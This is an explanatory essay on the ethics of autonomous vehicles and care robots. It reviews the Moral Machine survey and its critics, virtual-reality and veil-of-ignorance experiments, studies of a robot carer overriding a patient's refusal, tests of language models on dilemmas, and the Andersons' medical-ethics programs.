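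Awad and colleagues measured how much each factor mattered by calculating its average marginal component effect, which is the difference that one attribute makes to the probability that users spare a character, averaged over everything else that varies. For age the effect is 0.49, so the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. Since saving one group meant killing the other, users must have saved the young in roughly 74.5% of these cases and the old in 25.5%.

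The effect of 0.49 is an average, so it does not show what share of people prefer the young. It would appear if every user saved the young about three times in four, or if 49% of users always saved them and the rest clicked at random. A regulator would want to know which of these was true, because a mild preference that everyone shares is easier to act on than a firm one that half the public lacks.

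Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. They also favoured people who crossed legally and people of higher status. They had weaker preferences for sparing fit people, women, and pedestrians over passengers, and for letting the car stay on course. Among individual characters, they spared babies most. They spared criminals less often than dogs. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, gives this as an example of an unethical choice in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*.

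Awad and colleagues then took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by how similar their nine effects were. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America together with France and some places with a history of French influence.

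The preference for saving the young was strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. Southern users also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets, and stronger preferences for saving women and fit people. The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and the moderate one for people who obey the signal varied little among the three clusters.

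Some of the differences correlate with social conditions. Users in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less likely to spare jaywalkers, perhaps because people there are used to others following the rules. Users in countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to a victim's social status. This second correlation is a good reason not to program cars to match local preferences, because a car in a very unequal country would then be more likely to kill poor people.

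Awad and colleagues want policymakers to know where the public is likely to object. They don't ask governments to follow the survey results, although some of them also helped build a voting model from the data. Germany's ethics commission, for instance, would forbid any distinction by age. A government that adopts this rule should be ready to explain it if a car kills a child to spare an adult.

### The missing third answer

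Users of the Moral Machine could not say that a victim's age or gender should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this restriction produced many of the unequal preferences. They recruited 3,003 people in samples chosen to resemble the populations of the United States and Britain, and divided them at random into two groups. After exclusions, nearly all for failed attention checks, 2,352 remained. One group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and a car that kills women to save men. The other could also choose a car that treats men and women equally.

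When people had to choose which group to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, with 87.7% saving women over men. But when people could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% chose it for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions, and the exception was whether to save more people or fewer.

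Bigman and Gray support their criticism with a thought experiment. If the website had made users choose between black and white pedestrians, the averages might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars on the road that discriminate by race.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answer in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the third option had an unfair advantage because the word "kill" appears only in the first two. They argue that an equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. They add that users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when they clicked, and that the age effect would have vanished if millions had done so.

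Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated the complaint about wording. In a second study of 843 Americans, they worded the third option as a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But with the new wording, the share choosing equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, as Awad and colleagues note, and 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

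In a third study, 993 people chose between two cars. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger and whether the car had to swerve. The other's also depended on age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data. After a session, users could set a slider for each factor to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The final settings of 585,531 users confirmed the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people who cross legally. For gender, fitness, swerving and the choice between pedestrians and passengers, the most common setting was equal treatment. Social status was the only factor on which users contradicted their earlier choices, favouring people of higher status in the cases but equal treatment on the slider.

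The sliders also have a weakness, because each one started roughly where the user's earlier choices had put it. Someone who had just saved several children started with the slider set to favor children and had to move it to ask for equality. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, and Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only the sliders that people had moved. But moving a slider slightly from a biased starting point still leaves most of the bias in place.

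| Factor | Moral Machine cases | Bigman and Gray, with a third option | Moral Machine sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strong preference for more | Save more | Save more |
| Age | Strong preference for the young | About 80% for equal treatment | Save the young |
| Obeying the signal | Moderate preference for the lawful | Equal treatment at first; 53.1% for the lawful after rewording | Save the lawful |
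| Social status | Preference for higher status | 84.7% would ignore it, after rewording | Equal treatment |
| Gender | Weak preference for women | 97.9% for equal treatment | Equal treatment |

People want cars to save more lives, however researchers ask. When given the option, they also want cars to ignore gender and status. The main disagreement is over age, because people favour the young when they answer with sliders but not when they answer Bigman and Gray's question. A government could cite a large survey to support either sparing children or treating everyone alike, so it can't rely on public opinion to decide how cars should treat age.

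### Who answered

The Moral Machine's users were volunteers. Most were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues concede that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word on what societies want.

The researchers offer two pieces of evidence that the bias had little effect on the results. Nearly 500,000 users filled in a questionnaire about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both favoured saving women, for example, though women did so more strongly. The researchers also reweighted the American answers to match the population. If women make up half of a country but only a quarter of a sample, this method gives each woman's answers a weight of two and each man's a weight of two-thirds. The direction and order of the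 effects stayed the same, apart from the very small preference for saving pedestrians over passengers.

Reweighting corrects only for characteristics that researchers have measured, so it can't account for people who closed the page because they found the game distasteful. Bigman and Gray's forced choices are better evidence, because their respondents were much more like the general public and still gave the same answers as the Moral Machine's players. So at least in the United States and Britain, the lack of a third option probably distorted the results more than the shortage of women and older people did.

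Awad and colleagues add that their users resemble the keen, well-connected people who are likely to adopt self-driving cars early. This helps a company that wants to know its customers, but is less reassuring to an 80-year-old pedestrian who never goes online.

### Whether driving contains dilemmas

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects to the cases themselves. In the trolley problem one person makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow. A self-driving car makes a long series of choices, and its sensors never give it complete information. Roff expects such cars to rely on a type of mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process, which works roughly like this:

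1. The program holds a belief about its surroundings, in the form of a probability for each situation it might be in.
2. For each available action, it estimates how the situation could change and how much reward would follow. The designers define the reward, and later rewards count for less than immediate ones.
3. It picks the action with the highest expected total.
4. It takes new sensor readings, updates its belief and starts again.

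A car is approaching a parked van, and there is a 2% chance that a child is hidden behind it. The car can keep its speed or slow down, which adds a second or two to the trip but gives the sensors time to see round the van. If it slows, it can stop when a child steps out; otherwise, it may reach the van with no good option left. The Moral Machine's cases begin only at that point, after the important moral choice has been made.

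Roff also doubts that designers could simply build the public's answers into a machine. A system that learns from rewards would need hundreds or thousands of trolley-like cases to train on, and someone would have to mark the right answer in each. A survey can show only what people think is right, which may not be what morality requires. She would rather examine what designers reward, including how they weigh comfort against saving energy, and who benefits from the cars. For example, shops might use them to deliver food to wealthy customers while poor districts without a supermarket get no service.

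Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often dilemmas occur, because drivers may die before they can report one or survive without realising they faced one. They argue that people should agree beforehand on how to resolve such cases, however rare they are. Bonnefon and colleagues go further and say that the software would need a rule even if no such case ever arose.

The reply addresses the complaint that dilemmas are rare, but Roff's main objection is that outcomes are uncertain. The car she describes would never face a choice between the certain death of one person and the certain death of ten. It would have a 3% chance of hitting somebody on one path and a 1% chance on another, and a rule about certain deaths provides no way to compare those risks. Awad and colleagues admit that assuming a car knows who everybody is and who will die is technologically unrealistic, but say they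 needed the assumption to keep the project manageable.

Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, defends the trolley problem on the narrower grounds that it isolates the questions of whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. The same seems true of the surveys. A designer could reasonably conclude from them that the number of people in danger should count and that their gender should not, but would learn nothing about how much to slow down for the van.

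Questions about risk would be more useful for that purpose. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest asking whether a car may avoid a motorcyclist by swerving into a wall if its passenger is more likely to survive the crash than the motorcyclist. Engineers could supply other questions. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated car that considers only its own risk with one that also considers everyone else's. The second car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Researchers could ask passengers whether they would accept that exchange, and pedestrians whether it reduces their risk enough.

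People may not answer questions about risk consistently. Roff points to the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, in which people choosing between gambles break the standard rules of rational choice. A survey would therefore need several versions of each question, to check that small changes in wording don't reverse the answers. The dilemma surveys need the same check, as the dispute over age shows.

### Whether preferences should count at all

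According to Savulescu and colleagues, the philosopher John Harris calls the Moral Machine work "useless" and finds it "outrageous in the extreme" that mere preferences might decide who lives and who dies. In his view, better samples and better questions would not help, because a preference does not justify killing anyone.

Harris's view has some historical support, since large majorities once believed that women should be subordinate to men and that heretics deserved punishment. Savulescu and colleagues add that in smaller trolley studies many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. They agree with Harris that a preference for one's own ethnic group should not influence policy, however strong it is.

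But Savulescu and colleagues ask what would replace the public's judgement. Moral theories disagree even about the original trolley problem. Utilitarians would divert the trolley, some duty-based philosophers would refuse, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance. These theories also rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, and experiments have found that changes in wording sway philosophers too. Ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with what they call the "tyranny of the unusual few".

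They also appeal to democracy. A law can be legitimate even if most people dislike it, as long as they had a part in making it. But while a policy is still under discussion, public support counts in its favour, though other reasons can outweigh it. This seems right, but Harris is still partly right, because nobody should count clicks and program the most popular choice into a car. Awad and colleagues do not propose this, since they say that public preferences should not necessarily settle ethical policy.

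There may also be better reasons for a preference than its popularity. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, credits Harris himself with the "fair innings argument", which says that medical resources should help everyone reach a reasonable length of life, about 70 years when Harris first wrote. Someone could prefer to save a child for that reason without having seen any survey. A government needs a way to tell such preferences from prejudices.

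### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure for this, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It adapts an idea from John Rawls. In his version, one person compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and adjusts both until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from the public and the result is a policy. It has four main steps:

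1. Researchers collect people's preferences and screen them. They check that the sample represents the whole population, that respondents understood the question and had time to think, and that the answers survive irrelevant changes in wording or order. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do.
2. Deliberators gather the moral theories that philosophers take seriously, along with relevant principles and professional guidelines, and look at which of them support each preference.
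3. Members of the public discuss the matter in citizens' juries where this is feasible. Their conclusions go to a smaller group of policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people, who work out what the preferences and theories imply in practice.
4. The group recommends a policy, which then goes through the normal democratic process. Once the cars are on the road, auditors collect their actual decisions and check that they make ethical sense.

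For Savulescu and colleagues, a preference gains support as more theories endorse it. They drop any preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. Unlike Rawls, they do not expect anyone to revise the theories or to agree on one of them.

Savulescu and colleagues test some of the Moral Machine's results against three ethical theories. Utilitarians support the preference for saving more lives because it produces more welfare. Contractualists, who choose from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, support it because it improves everyone's chances. With one passenger and ten pedestrians, someone equally likely to be any of the 11 has a 10 in 11 chance of dying if the car stays on course and a 1 in 11 chance if it swerves. The Kantian approach, as they describe it, rejects such trade-offs. They keep the preference because the support of two theories and strong public support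 outweigh the Kantian objection.

The preference for saving women fails because all three theories reject it. Preferences about ethnicity or religion would fail for the same reason.

Whether age should count remains an open question. Utilitarians favour the young, who have more life ahead of them, and contractualists plausibly would too, but Kantians object to any such distinction. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that perhaps only large differences should count, so that a car would save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but treat a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old alike. They admit they have no ready method for deciding cases where the theories disagree.

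They also discuss disability, which the Moral Machine left out. In the "Intensive Care Lifeboat" study, which one of them helped to run, people decided whom to save when there was not enough intensive care for everyone. Given a choice between saving one life and five, 107 of 109 participants saved the five. When they chose between two infants, they favoured the one who would live much longer, but tended to toss a coin if one would live 40 years and the other 41. Participants always put infants without a disability first, even when the disability was mild.

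This last preference may be prejudice. Disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives, and other people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel in the same position. Savulescu and colleagues want better evidence about particular disabilities before anyone acts on this preference. The participants said only whom they would save, not who should write the rule for a ward or its software, and a hospital can't infer that from their choices. Savulescu has since used the procedure to produce an algorithm for allocating ventilators in a pandemic.

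The procedure is a clear improvement on both counting clicks and ignoring them, but those who proposed it apply its first step less strictly than it requires. They accept the Moral Machine's preferences as robust partly because people who saw only pictures answered much like people who also read a description. (Awad and colleagues found larger effects among those who read it, though the preferences pointed the same way.) But both groups chose between the same two options. When Bigman and Gray added a third, most people stopped favouring the young, so the age preference should not pass the screening until someone explains why the answers differ.

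The second step gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the list of theories. Savulescu and colleagues accept that a fairly small group will make the final decisions, and think this is unavoidable when the technology is complicated. Even after the group settles the list, a theory can have several versions. Savulescu and colleagues count contractualism in favour of saving the greater number, but Leben's algorithm, which also comes from Rawls, would protect the person at highest risk even when more people were likely to die. A group that preferred Leben's version would count contractualism against saving the greater number.

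## Controlled experiments on people and on language models

The dispute over age centered on an experiment in which Bigman and Gray let chance decide which respondents could choose equal treatment, a method called random assignment. In a large enough sample, this gives both groups roughly the same mix of drivers and non-drivers, cautious and reckless people, and traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups then answer differently by more than chance would explain, the change in the question must be the cause. An ordinary survey can't establish this, because the people who answer one questionnaire may differ from those who answer another. But random assignment doesn't make a sample resemble the public, so an experiment can show what changes people's answers without showing how many people in a country hold each view.

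Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, applied the method to the tunnel problem. Of the 363 Czechs who finished their online survey, 176 imagined sitting in the car when someone falls in its path, and the other 187 imagined voting in a referendum on how all such cars should behave. The pedestrian was left to die by 73.3% of the passengers and 79.7% of the voters, although we might expect passengers to be more selfish. A gap that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the wording made no difference (p = 0.15). By a standard calculation, the figures are compatible with voters being from 15 percentage points more likely to sacrifice the pedestrian to 2 points less likely, so the sample was too small to show whether the wording matters.

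Either way, most people protected the passenger when only one life was at stake on each side, as Bonnefon and colleagues had also found.

Zackova and Romportl recommend the voting version for public consultations because they think it is less biased. Among participants who imagined being passengers, 35% of women and 21% of men chose their own death (p = 0.057), and some personality traits were also linked to the choice. They found no such links among the voters. This supports the recommendation only weakly, because they tested many traits and some links would probably appear by chance. An answer is also not obviously biased just because cooperative people give it more often.

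### Steering in virtual reality

Someone reading a dilemma on a screen has time to think and doesn't have to steer. Virtual reality puts people in the driver's seat, or on the bridge of the trolley problem, and makes them act. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers on such research, and some of the experiments found that people responded very differently in virtual reality than in writing. In one with 40 people, 70% pushed the man off the bridge in virtual reality, while only 20% endorsed pushing him in a written survey. In another, with 107 people, the figures were 43% and 30.8%. People may act in ways they would condemn on paper, but they may also find it easier to push a man who is only a computer graphic.

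Traffic dilemmas seem less sensitive to the medium. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 85 people to a headset or a desktop screen. Each person chose which of two obstacles to spare in 20 cases set in a realistic street and 20 described in text. The headset group had about four seconds per case, and the desktop group had no time limit. Across the conditions of this study and a second one, people saved children in about 90% of cases, women in about 60% and elderly people in about 10%.

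Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that the methods measure much the same thing, which suggests that researchers can study these choices without an expensive driving simulator. The result also leaves Bigman and Gray's objection to the Moral Machine unresolved, because the drivers in virtual reality also had to choose between two victims and didn't have the option of a car that ignores age.

The evidence is also less clear for age than for gender. The comparison of headset and desktop was too imprecise to rule out an effect on age preferences. In the second study, all 93 participants wore headsets, and they valued elderly people more highly in the realistic street than in the text. The word "elderly" may make age more prominent than a figure by the road does, or the figures may not have looked old enough.

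*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) tested 189 participants on a wider range of cases. The virtual car travelled at 36 km/h through fog, which left participants four seconds to pick a lane once figures came into view. With one adult in one lane and two, four or six in the other, at most 12 of the 189 hit the larger group. Participants also tended to spare younger people over older ones. To check that participants weren't sparing children only because they were small, the researchers added kneeling adults of the same height, and participants still favoured the child.

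Most participants drove onto the pavement and hit one adult if that saved a larger group, especially a group of three or more. Most also hit an adult on the pavement to save a child in the road. The researchers had expected people to protect pedestrians on the pavement, who have not accepted the risk of standing in the road. In these cases, participants gave much less weight to consent to risk than to the number of people or their age.

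Participants could also sacrifice themselves by driving off a cliff at the end of one lane instead of hitting the two to seven adults standing in the other. About half were consistently willing to do so. In the model that best fitted all participants' choices, the switch to self-sacrifice came between four and five lives saved. These choices are closer to what Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents called moral than to what they wanted to buy.

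Participants who drove off the virtual cliff were in no real danger, however. Some said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anybody, so they may have seen a choice between injuring several people and certainly dying themselves. Others left the experiment because they disliked hitting the figures, which removed some of the people with the strongest objections. Results on self-sacrifice also vary across the other studies that Pucci and Gagliardi review. In one with 189 people, about 70% sacrificed themselves for five to seven pedestrians, while in another with 15 people, nobody did. A carmaker could not tell from these results how much real danger its customers would accept.

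Time pressure makes the choices even less informative. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, gave 105 people either four seconds or one second to choose between lanes. In some trials one lane was empty, so hitting anything was almost certainly a mistake. The error rate in those trials was 2.8% with four seconds and 12.0% with one. In a study covered by the 2025 review, 32 drivers had two seconds to respond in poor visibility, and more than a third failed to save five pedestrians even when nobody was in the other path. These drivers may value life as much as anyone, so the way they steered is weak evidence of their values.

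The 2017 experiment also tried to predict people's choices by giving each kind of obstacle a single "value of life". Leaving aside any preference for a lane, the chance of sparing A rather than B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(value of A − value of B))).

When participants had four seconds to decide, the model estimated the value of a boy at 2.76 and a man at 2.12. The difference of 0.64 implies a 65.5% chance that a participant would save the boy. The model predicted 91.6% of choices correctly, but a cruder one that gave every individual human the same value predicted 91.2%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from easy choices, such as a person against an object, and the experiment is weak evidence on whether a single scale can rank one person against another. For instance, the model gave the man a slightly higher value than the woman, but only five trials set the two against each other, too few to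 guide a car's design, and participants sacrificed the man in four of them.

Sütfeld and colleagues argue that moral judgement depends heavily on context, so a car's ethics should match the decisions people make in the same context. Keeling (2017) objects to this approach in a commentary with the same title as their paper. The argument has a gap. If people swerve towards elderly pedestrians in a simulator, it doesn't follow that they should, or that a manufacturer may program every car to do the same. Faulhaber and colleagues admit this difficulty, though they offer their results as a basis for an algorithm. The errors people make under time pressure are another reason not to copy drivers, since a car's moral choices can be worked out months before a crash.

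### Choosing without knowing who you are

Panel members can often tell which rule would suit them. One who walks to work, for example, might be more likely than one who drives to want cars to protect pedestrians. To counter this, Huang, Greene and Bazerman turned Rawls's veil of ignorance into a short exercise and tested it in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants (*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, 2019).

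One experiment, with 735 people, concerned a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. It had two stages:

1. Everyone said what they would selfishly want the car to do without knowing who they were. One group had a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, so each of the ten positions was equally likely. The comparison group had the odds reversed.
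2. Everyone then judged the ordinary version of the case, and said how acceptable it was to program the car to save the most lives.

If you are equally likely to be any of the ten people involved, you have a 90% chance of surviving if the car swerves and a 10% chance if it stays on course. With the odds reversed, staying on course is safer for you. Both groups had to calculate probabilities and imagine being other people, but only the group given equal odds did so impartially. Afterwards, that group was more in favour of saving the nine.

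Comparing against participants given reversed odds could exaggerate the effect, because they had just worked out that they would want the car to protect its passenger. But in an experiment on the footbridge case, the comparison group did no reasoning exercise beforehand, and the veil-of-ignorance exercise still made people more willing to save the larger number. According to Huang and colleagues, the effect also appeared when people made a real donation to one of two charities, one more effective than the other.

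Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, applied the exercise to ventilators while American hospitals feared running out of them. In their scenario, a hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Participants in the veil group imagined an equal chance of being either patient. They would then gain an average of 7.5 years under "first come, first served" (a 50% chance of 15 more years), compared with 27.5 years if the younger patient gets the ventilator (a 50% chance of 55 more years).

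The researchers ran the experiment with 414 people and repeated it with 1,276. Both times, those who did the exercise were more willing to save the younger patient when they later judged the case without the veil. The change was greatest among older participants, who otherwise opposed favouring the young but supported it after the exercise. A hospital committee of people in their sixties might therefore write a different ventilator rule from a younger committee, and a few minutes behind the veil could bring their rules closer together.

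The exercise favours whichever option has the better average outcome, though, because participants are asked to choose selfishly and know their exact odds and the years at stake. Someone might support "first come, first served" because they think a hospital shouldn't rank patients by age, whatever their own age. The exercise could lead that person to give up a principle as easily as it leads someone else to set aside self-interest. Participants also gave their verdicts soon afterwards, so a committee that meets for months might return to its earlier views.

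A committee could instead use the veil of ignorance to choose general principles. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* takes up Gabriel's proposal to do this for AI, partly because the public can examine a principle more easily than a huge set of individual verdicts. People then don't have to settle every crash separately, although somebody still has to apply the principle to the cyclist and the oncoming car.

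### A patient who refuses her medication

People can dislike a decision itself, or dislike that a machine made it. An experiment can separate the two reactions by attributing the same decision to a person in one version and to a machine in another. Bigman and Gray have studied aversion to machines making moral decisions in both driving and medicine.

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, did this with a case that also appears in work on medication-reminder robots. In 2035, a carer called Lena looks after a physically ill patient with no mental impairment, who refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains why the patient should take it, then either respects her decision or tells her she must take it anyway. The researchers randomly assigned 524 Portuguese and Brazilian participants to one of eight versions, which differed in whether Lena was a nurse or a robot,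 whether she respected or overrode the refusal, and whether she stressed the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of not taking it.

| Average rating of Lena, from 1 to 7 | Respects the refusal | Overrides it | Effect size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.082 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.016 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.013 |

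Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors in the analysis. By this measure, Lena's decision accounts for about a quarter of the variation in warmth, but less than 2% of the variation in competence or trustworthiness. So people rated her as slightly more competent and trustworthy when she decided to override, but much less warm. The gain in trustworthiness appeared only when she had stressed the benefits of the medicine; when she had stressed the harm of refusing it, people trusted her equally whichever decision she made.

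Whether Lena was a nurse or a robot made no significant difference to moral acceptability, but people held the nurse more responsible (4.44, against 3.30 for the robot). A hospital could therefore introduce a robot whose decisions patients find as acceptable as a nurse's, without anyone being sure whom to blame when one of those decisions goes wrong.

Laakasuo and colleagues, whose scenario Soares and colleagues adapted, got a different result in their six studies. Their participants accepted a robot as readily as a nurse when it respected the refusal, but judged the robot more harshly when it medicated the patient by force. They also trusted human carers more, whichever decision the carer made. Force may explain the harsher judgment, since Lena only insists, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two sets of studies, which also differed in wording and samples. A single experiment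 with both a robot that insists and one that uses force would test this better.

Other research suggests that people judge machines by a different standard, at least in trolley cases. Soares and colleagues describe experiments by Malle and colleagues in which people expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save four. People blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. That would be a problem for Bracanović's proposal to give cars no rules for choosing between lives, because people might blame a car for staying in its lane where they would forgive a driver.

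A robot's appearance may affect how readily people accept it. Participants who read about the robot Lena picked the picture closest to what they had imagined, and those who had imagined a more human-like robot rated it slightly more acceptable, competent and warm. But because they chose the picture themselves, this part of the study was a survey rather than an experiment. People who already like robots may imagine more human-like ones, so a manufacturer can't conclude that giving its robot a face would make patients accept it more readily.

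The main comparison is stronger, though it also has a weakness. The researchers removed 317 of the original 841 participants, mostly for leaving more than half of the questions unanswered. If more people dropped out after reading one version of the story than another, the remaining groups might no longer be alike. The groups did match on age, sex, nationality and education, which is somewhat reassuring. Most participants were women, few worked in healthcare, and only about one in nine had ever needed care at home. People who depend on a nurse for their morning tablets might care either less or much more about warmth than these participants did.

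### Putting dilemmas to language models

Researchers have also given Moral Machine cases and trolley problems to language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Random assignment is easy here because a program can send the same case thousands of times and change one detail at random. Suppose a program asks a model 1,000 times whether a car should spare a child or an adult, and mentions the child first in half of the questions. If the model chooses to spare the child 90% of the time when the child comes first and 60% when the adult does, the average is 75%. Reporting only the average would hide how much the model's answer depends on who is mentioned first.

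A thousand answers from one model show how much that model's output varies under particular instructions, not how much a thousand people would differ, and the next version may behave differently. Asking in several languages is a useful check, since even people's answers can depend on language. Zackova and Romportl cite work by Costa and colleagues in which people made more utilitarian choices when they read the trolley problem in a foreign language, perhaps because the foreign language stirred less emotion. If a model's answers changed with the language, its training text would be a more likely cause, and patients in the same ward could get different advice depending on the language they typed in.

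A model's clinical advice can also depend on whom it is instructed to serve. For a man with a 10% risk of high-grade prostate cancer, a model might recommend a biopsy when instructed to advise the patient, but recommend waiting when instructed to help a hospital shorten its waiting list. The instructions would have changed the risk at which the model recommends a biopsy, so it would be misleading to call that threshold the model's own. An experimenter can measure the change by assigning the two instructions at random, but the patient would need to know which one the hospital uses.

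Even consistent answers would not show how a working system behaves. An automated driving system brakes based on sensor readings and a threshold that its designers set, not a written description of a child and an adult. In the clinic, a model might answer that a competent patient may refuse her tablets, while the ward software built around it keeps scheduling the dose because it has no way to record a refusal. To detect this problem, testers would have to run the whole system with a simulated patient who refuses the tablets.

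## Turning values into rules, votes and learned weights

It is easy to make ward software record a refused dose but harder to decide what it should do next, because "respect the patient's wishes" doesn't specify which refusals count, how long they last, or what to do when a missed dose is dangerous. The difficulty of turning a value into instructions that capture what people meant by it is called the specification problem.

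### Why values are hard to write down

In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues start from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. The ranking settles conflicts between the laws, but not what a robot should do when it can prevent either a grave harm to one person or a lesser harm to several.

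Simply adding up harms can give an ugly answer. In an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in a television transmitter room, and he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If a program counts each viewer's annoyance as a millionth of Jones's pain, it will leave him there until the match ends when more than a million people are watching.

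Even a clear ranking can go wrong once engineers turn it into numbers. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a small robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Asimov's laws. Every few seconds, its software predicted the consequences of the robot's plan and gave each violation a negative score, with the worst for breaking the first law. Suppose such a robot scored an injury to a person at −100 and disobedience at −10, and multiplied each score by its probability. Obeying an order with a 5% chance of injuring someone would score −5 and refusing it would score −10, so the robot would obey, although the first law is supposed to take priority. Changing −100 to −1,000 would make it refuse any order with more than a 1% chance of injury. Nallur warns that even a typing error in the code could reverse the robot's priorities.

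Terms such as "harm" also need measurable definitions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, ask whether "harm" means only injury or also covers misuse of the data a home robot collects, which could lead to blackmail or a refused mortgage. "Need" is no easier to measure. A hospital that estimates need from the past cost of a patient's care may overlook people who got too little care.

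Designers fail to foresee some cases. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking. A woman who has had a few drinks tries to use it to escape a violent partner, and it won't start. An engineer could add an exception for emergencies, but the car would then have to detect one, and other drunk drivers would learn to claim one. People would also disagree about whether she should drive, since she might kill someone. If the manufacturer decides, it may impose one culture's morality on another, as Fisher and colleagues point out.

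### Written rules and learned judgements

Engineers can write rules in advance or train a system on cases that people have already judged. Written rules are easier to check. For example, Nallur describes how Dennis and colleagues built a mathematical model of an autonomous aircraft and its surroundings. They used it to verify that the aircraft would always choose a plan that violated no ethical concerns or, if that was impossible, as few as possible. The proof covers only the situations in the model.

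Training doesn't require a complete moral theory, but someone has to mark the right answers, and moral philosophers disagree about many of them. Fisher and colleagues add that a trained system may be unable to explain why its choice was moral. It may also learn from an irrelevant pattern in the examples. If every patient whose refusal the ethicists accepted happened to be over 60, a program might learn to accept refusals from patients over 60 and override those from younger patients.

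### The Andersons' medical programs

Susan and Michael Anderson combined the two approaches. They took duties from the standard principles of medical ethics, and a program then learned from ethicists' verdicts how to balance them. In one example that Nallur describes, a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life, and a nurse can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

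The program's input is numbers showing how far each option satisfies or violates each duty. The table gives two invented cases, in which the scores for trying again are relative to those for accepting the refusal.

| Patient | Respecting autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened, and misunderstands the drug | −1 | +3 | +3 | Try again |
| Has thought about it for weeks | −3 | +3 | +3 | Accept the refusal |

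The rows add up to +5 and +3, which favours trying again both times and so doesn't match the ethicists' verdicts. The program instead looks for conditions that hold in every case where they said to try again and in none where they said to accept. Here, it might learn to try again if this avoids at least 3 points of harm and reduces autonomy by no more than 1 point.

The Andersons' first program, MedEthEx, learned the principle that, roughly, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would harm the patient or deprive them of a great benefit. According to Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, the Andersons say that nobody had stated this principle explicitly before. The program gave nurses advice with reasons, and they could ignore it.

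The Andersons then applied the method to EthEl, a medication reminder system that weighs the possible harm of a missed dose against the patient's autonomy. A robot using this approach could accept a patient's refusal of a vitamin tablet, since missing one does little damage, but report a refused heart drug to a doctor because the missed dose may become dangerous within hours. A later program, GenEth, helps ethicists find principles for other fields in the same way.

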